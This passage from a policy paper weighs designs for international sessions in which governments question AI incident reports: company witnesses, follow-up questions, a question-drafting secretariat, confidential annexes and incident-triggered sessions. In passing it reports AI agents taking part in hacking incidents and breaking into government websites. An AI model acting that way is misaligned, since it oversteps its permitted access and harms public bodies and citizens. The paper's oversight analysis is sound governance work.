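| A technical secretariat | The OECD collects reports but does not assess their substance | A few well-staffed delegations write most of the questions |
| Confidential annexes | METR published conclusions without much of the evidence | Nuclear regulators discuss their reports in private |
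| Sessions after incidents | Anthropic made three disclosures in ten weeks | The FMCP takes three months from first question to meeting |

#### Company witnesses

An AI session could let the engineer who runs a company's monitoring join by video, as the FMCP does for experts. The host government should answer first, because it made the pledge, and then let the company add factual detail. Otherwise its official could refer every hard question to the company.

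Companies might send lawyers and communications staff instead of engineers, particularly if an answer could be used in a lawsuit. Officials could also find it harder to criticise companies that are present. Anthropic has been fairly open about its models' failures. In September 2026, it judged that Claude's actions in several hacking incidents were misaligned but narrow in scope, and it published a transcript for others to analyse. Governments can't assume that every company would be as open.

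#### Follow-up questions

Each government that asks a question could receive one written reply within a week and ask one follow-up question in the meeting. In the Philadelphia example, the first answer about new monitoring would probably be that it works on all known cases. The government would then use its follow-up to ask about unknown cases. Without that second question, the session would add nothing to the company's own report.

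The main drawback is the time needed, as it would be at the FMCP, but that time could be easier to find in an AI session with only a handful of host countries, at least at first.

#### A technical secretariat that drafts questions

A small expert staff could read each report, compare it with known incidents and give all governments a list of suggested questions. Delegates from countries without an AI institute could choose from it or ignore it. In the FMCP, delegates have to turn the experts' findings into questions themselves.

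The OECD could be the host, since it already runs the Hiroshima framework and can ask for more information, but it would have to change its rule against assessing the substance of reports, and countries outside the OECD may not trust it to choose the questions. A list could also make delegations lazy. If everyone picks from the same 20 questions, governments learn little about what others care about. Expert staff also cost money, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

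#### Confidential annexes

A government could put sensitive details in an annex that only agreed reviewers may read. In its public answer, it would say that the annex exists, what the annex broadly covers and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR's report on Anthropic comes close to this, with a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

The public then has to trust the reviewers. That is easier to accept when the annex contains only a few technical details than when it contains most of the evidence, as in METR's case. An annex could also leak, and governments might share it only with their allies, leaving most of the world with the shorter public version. For these reasons, figures on how quickly companies find and report incidents should stay public.

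#### Sessions after incidents

An annual meeting could come almost a year after an incident, so governments may also want a way to call a short session quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to compare how incident reporting systems for AI could work in the United States. It covers harms that AI systems cause but not cases in which outsiders compromise those systems. Governments would have to set similar limits on which incidents an international session covers.

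The choice of trigger would affect how willing companies are to disclose incidents. If every disclosure led to a session, the governments of the most open companies would face the most questions, and other companies would learn to keep quiet. Anthropic's disclosures of incidents on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October would each have led to a session, while Google's three break-ins would not have led to one for about four months.

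A safer rule would let a government call a session when an AI system from another country has affected its public bodies or citizens, even if the company has not disclosed the incident. Australia could have used this rule after OpenAI's agents broke into its government's websites. The Philadelphia tip would not have qualified, because the company and the police are in the same country, so it would have had to wait for the annual meeting. Some governments would probably call sessions over trivial incidents to embarrass a rival. Requiring a second government to support each request would prevent some of this but would also slow the process.
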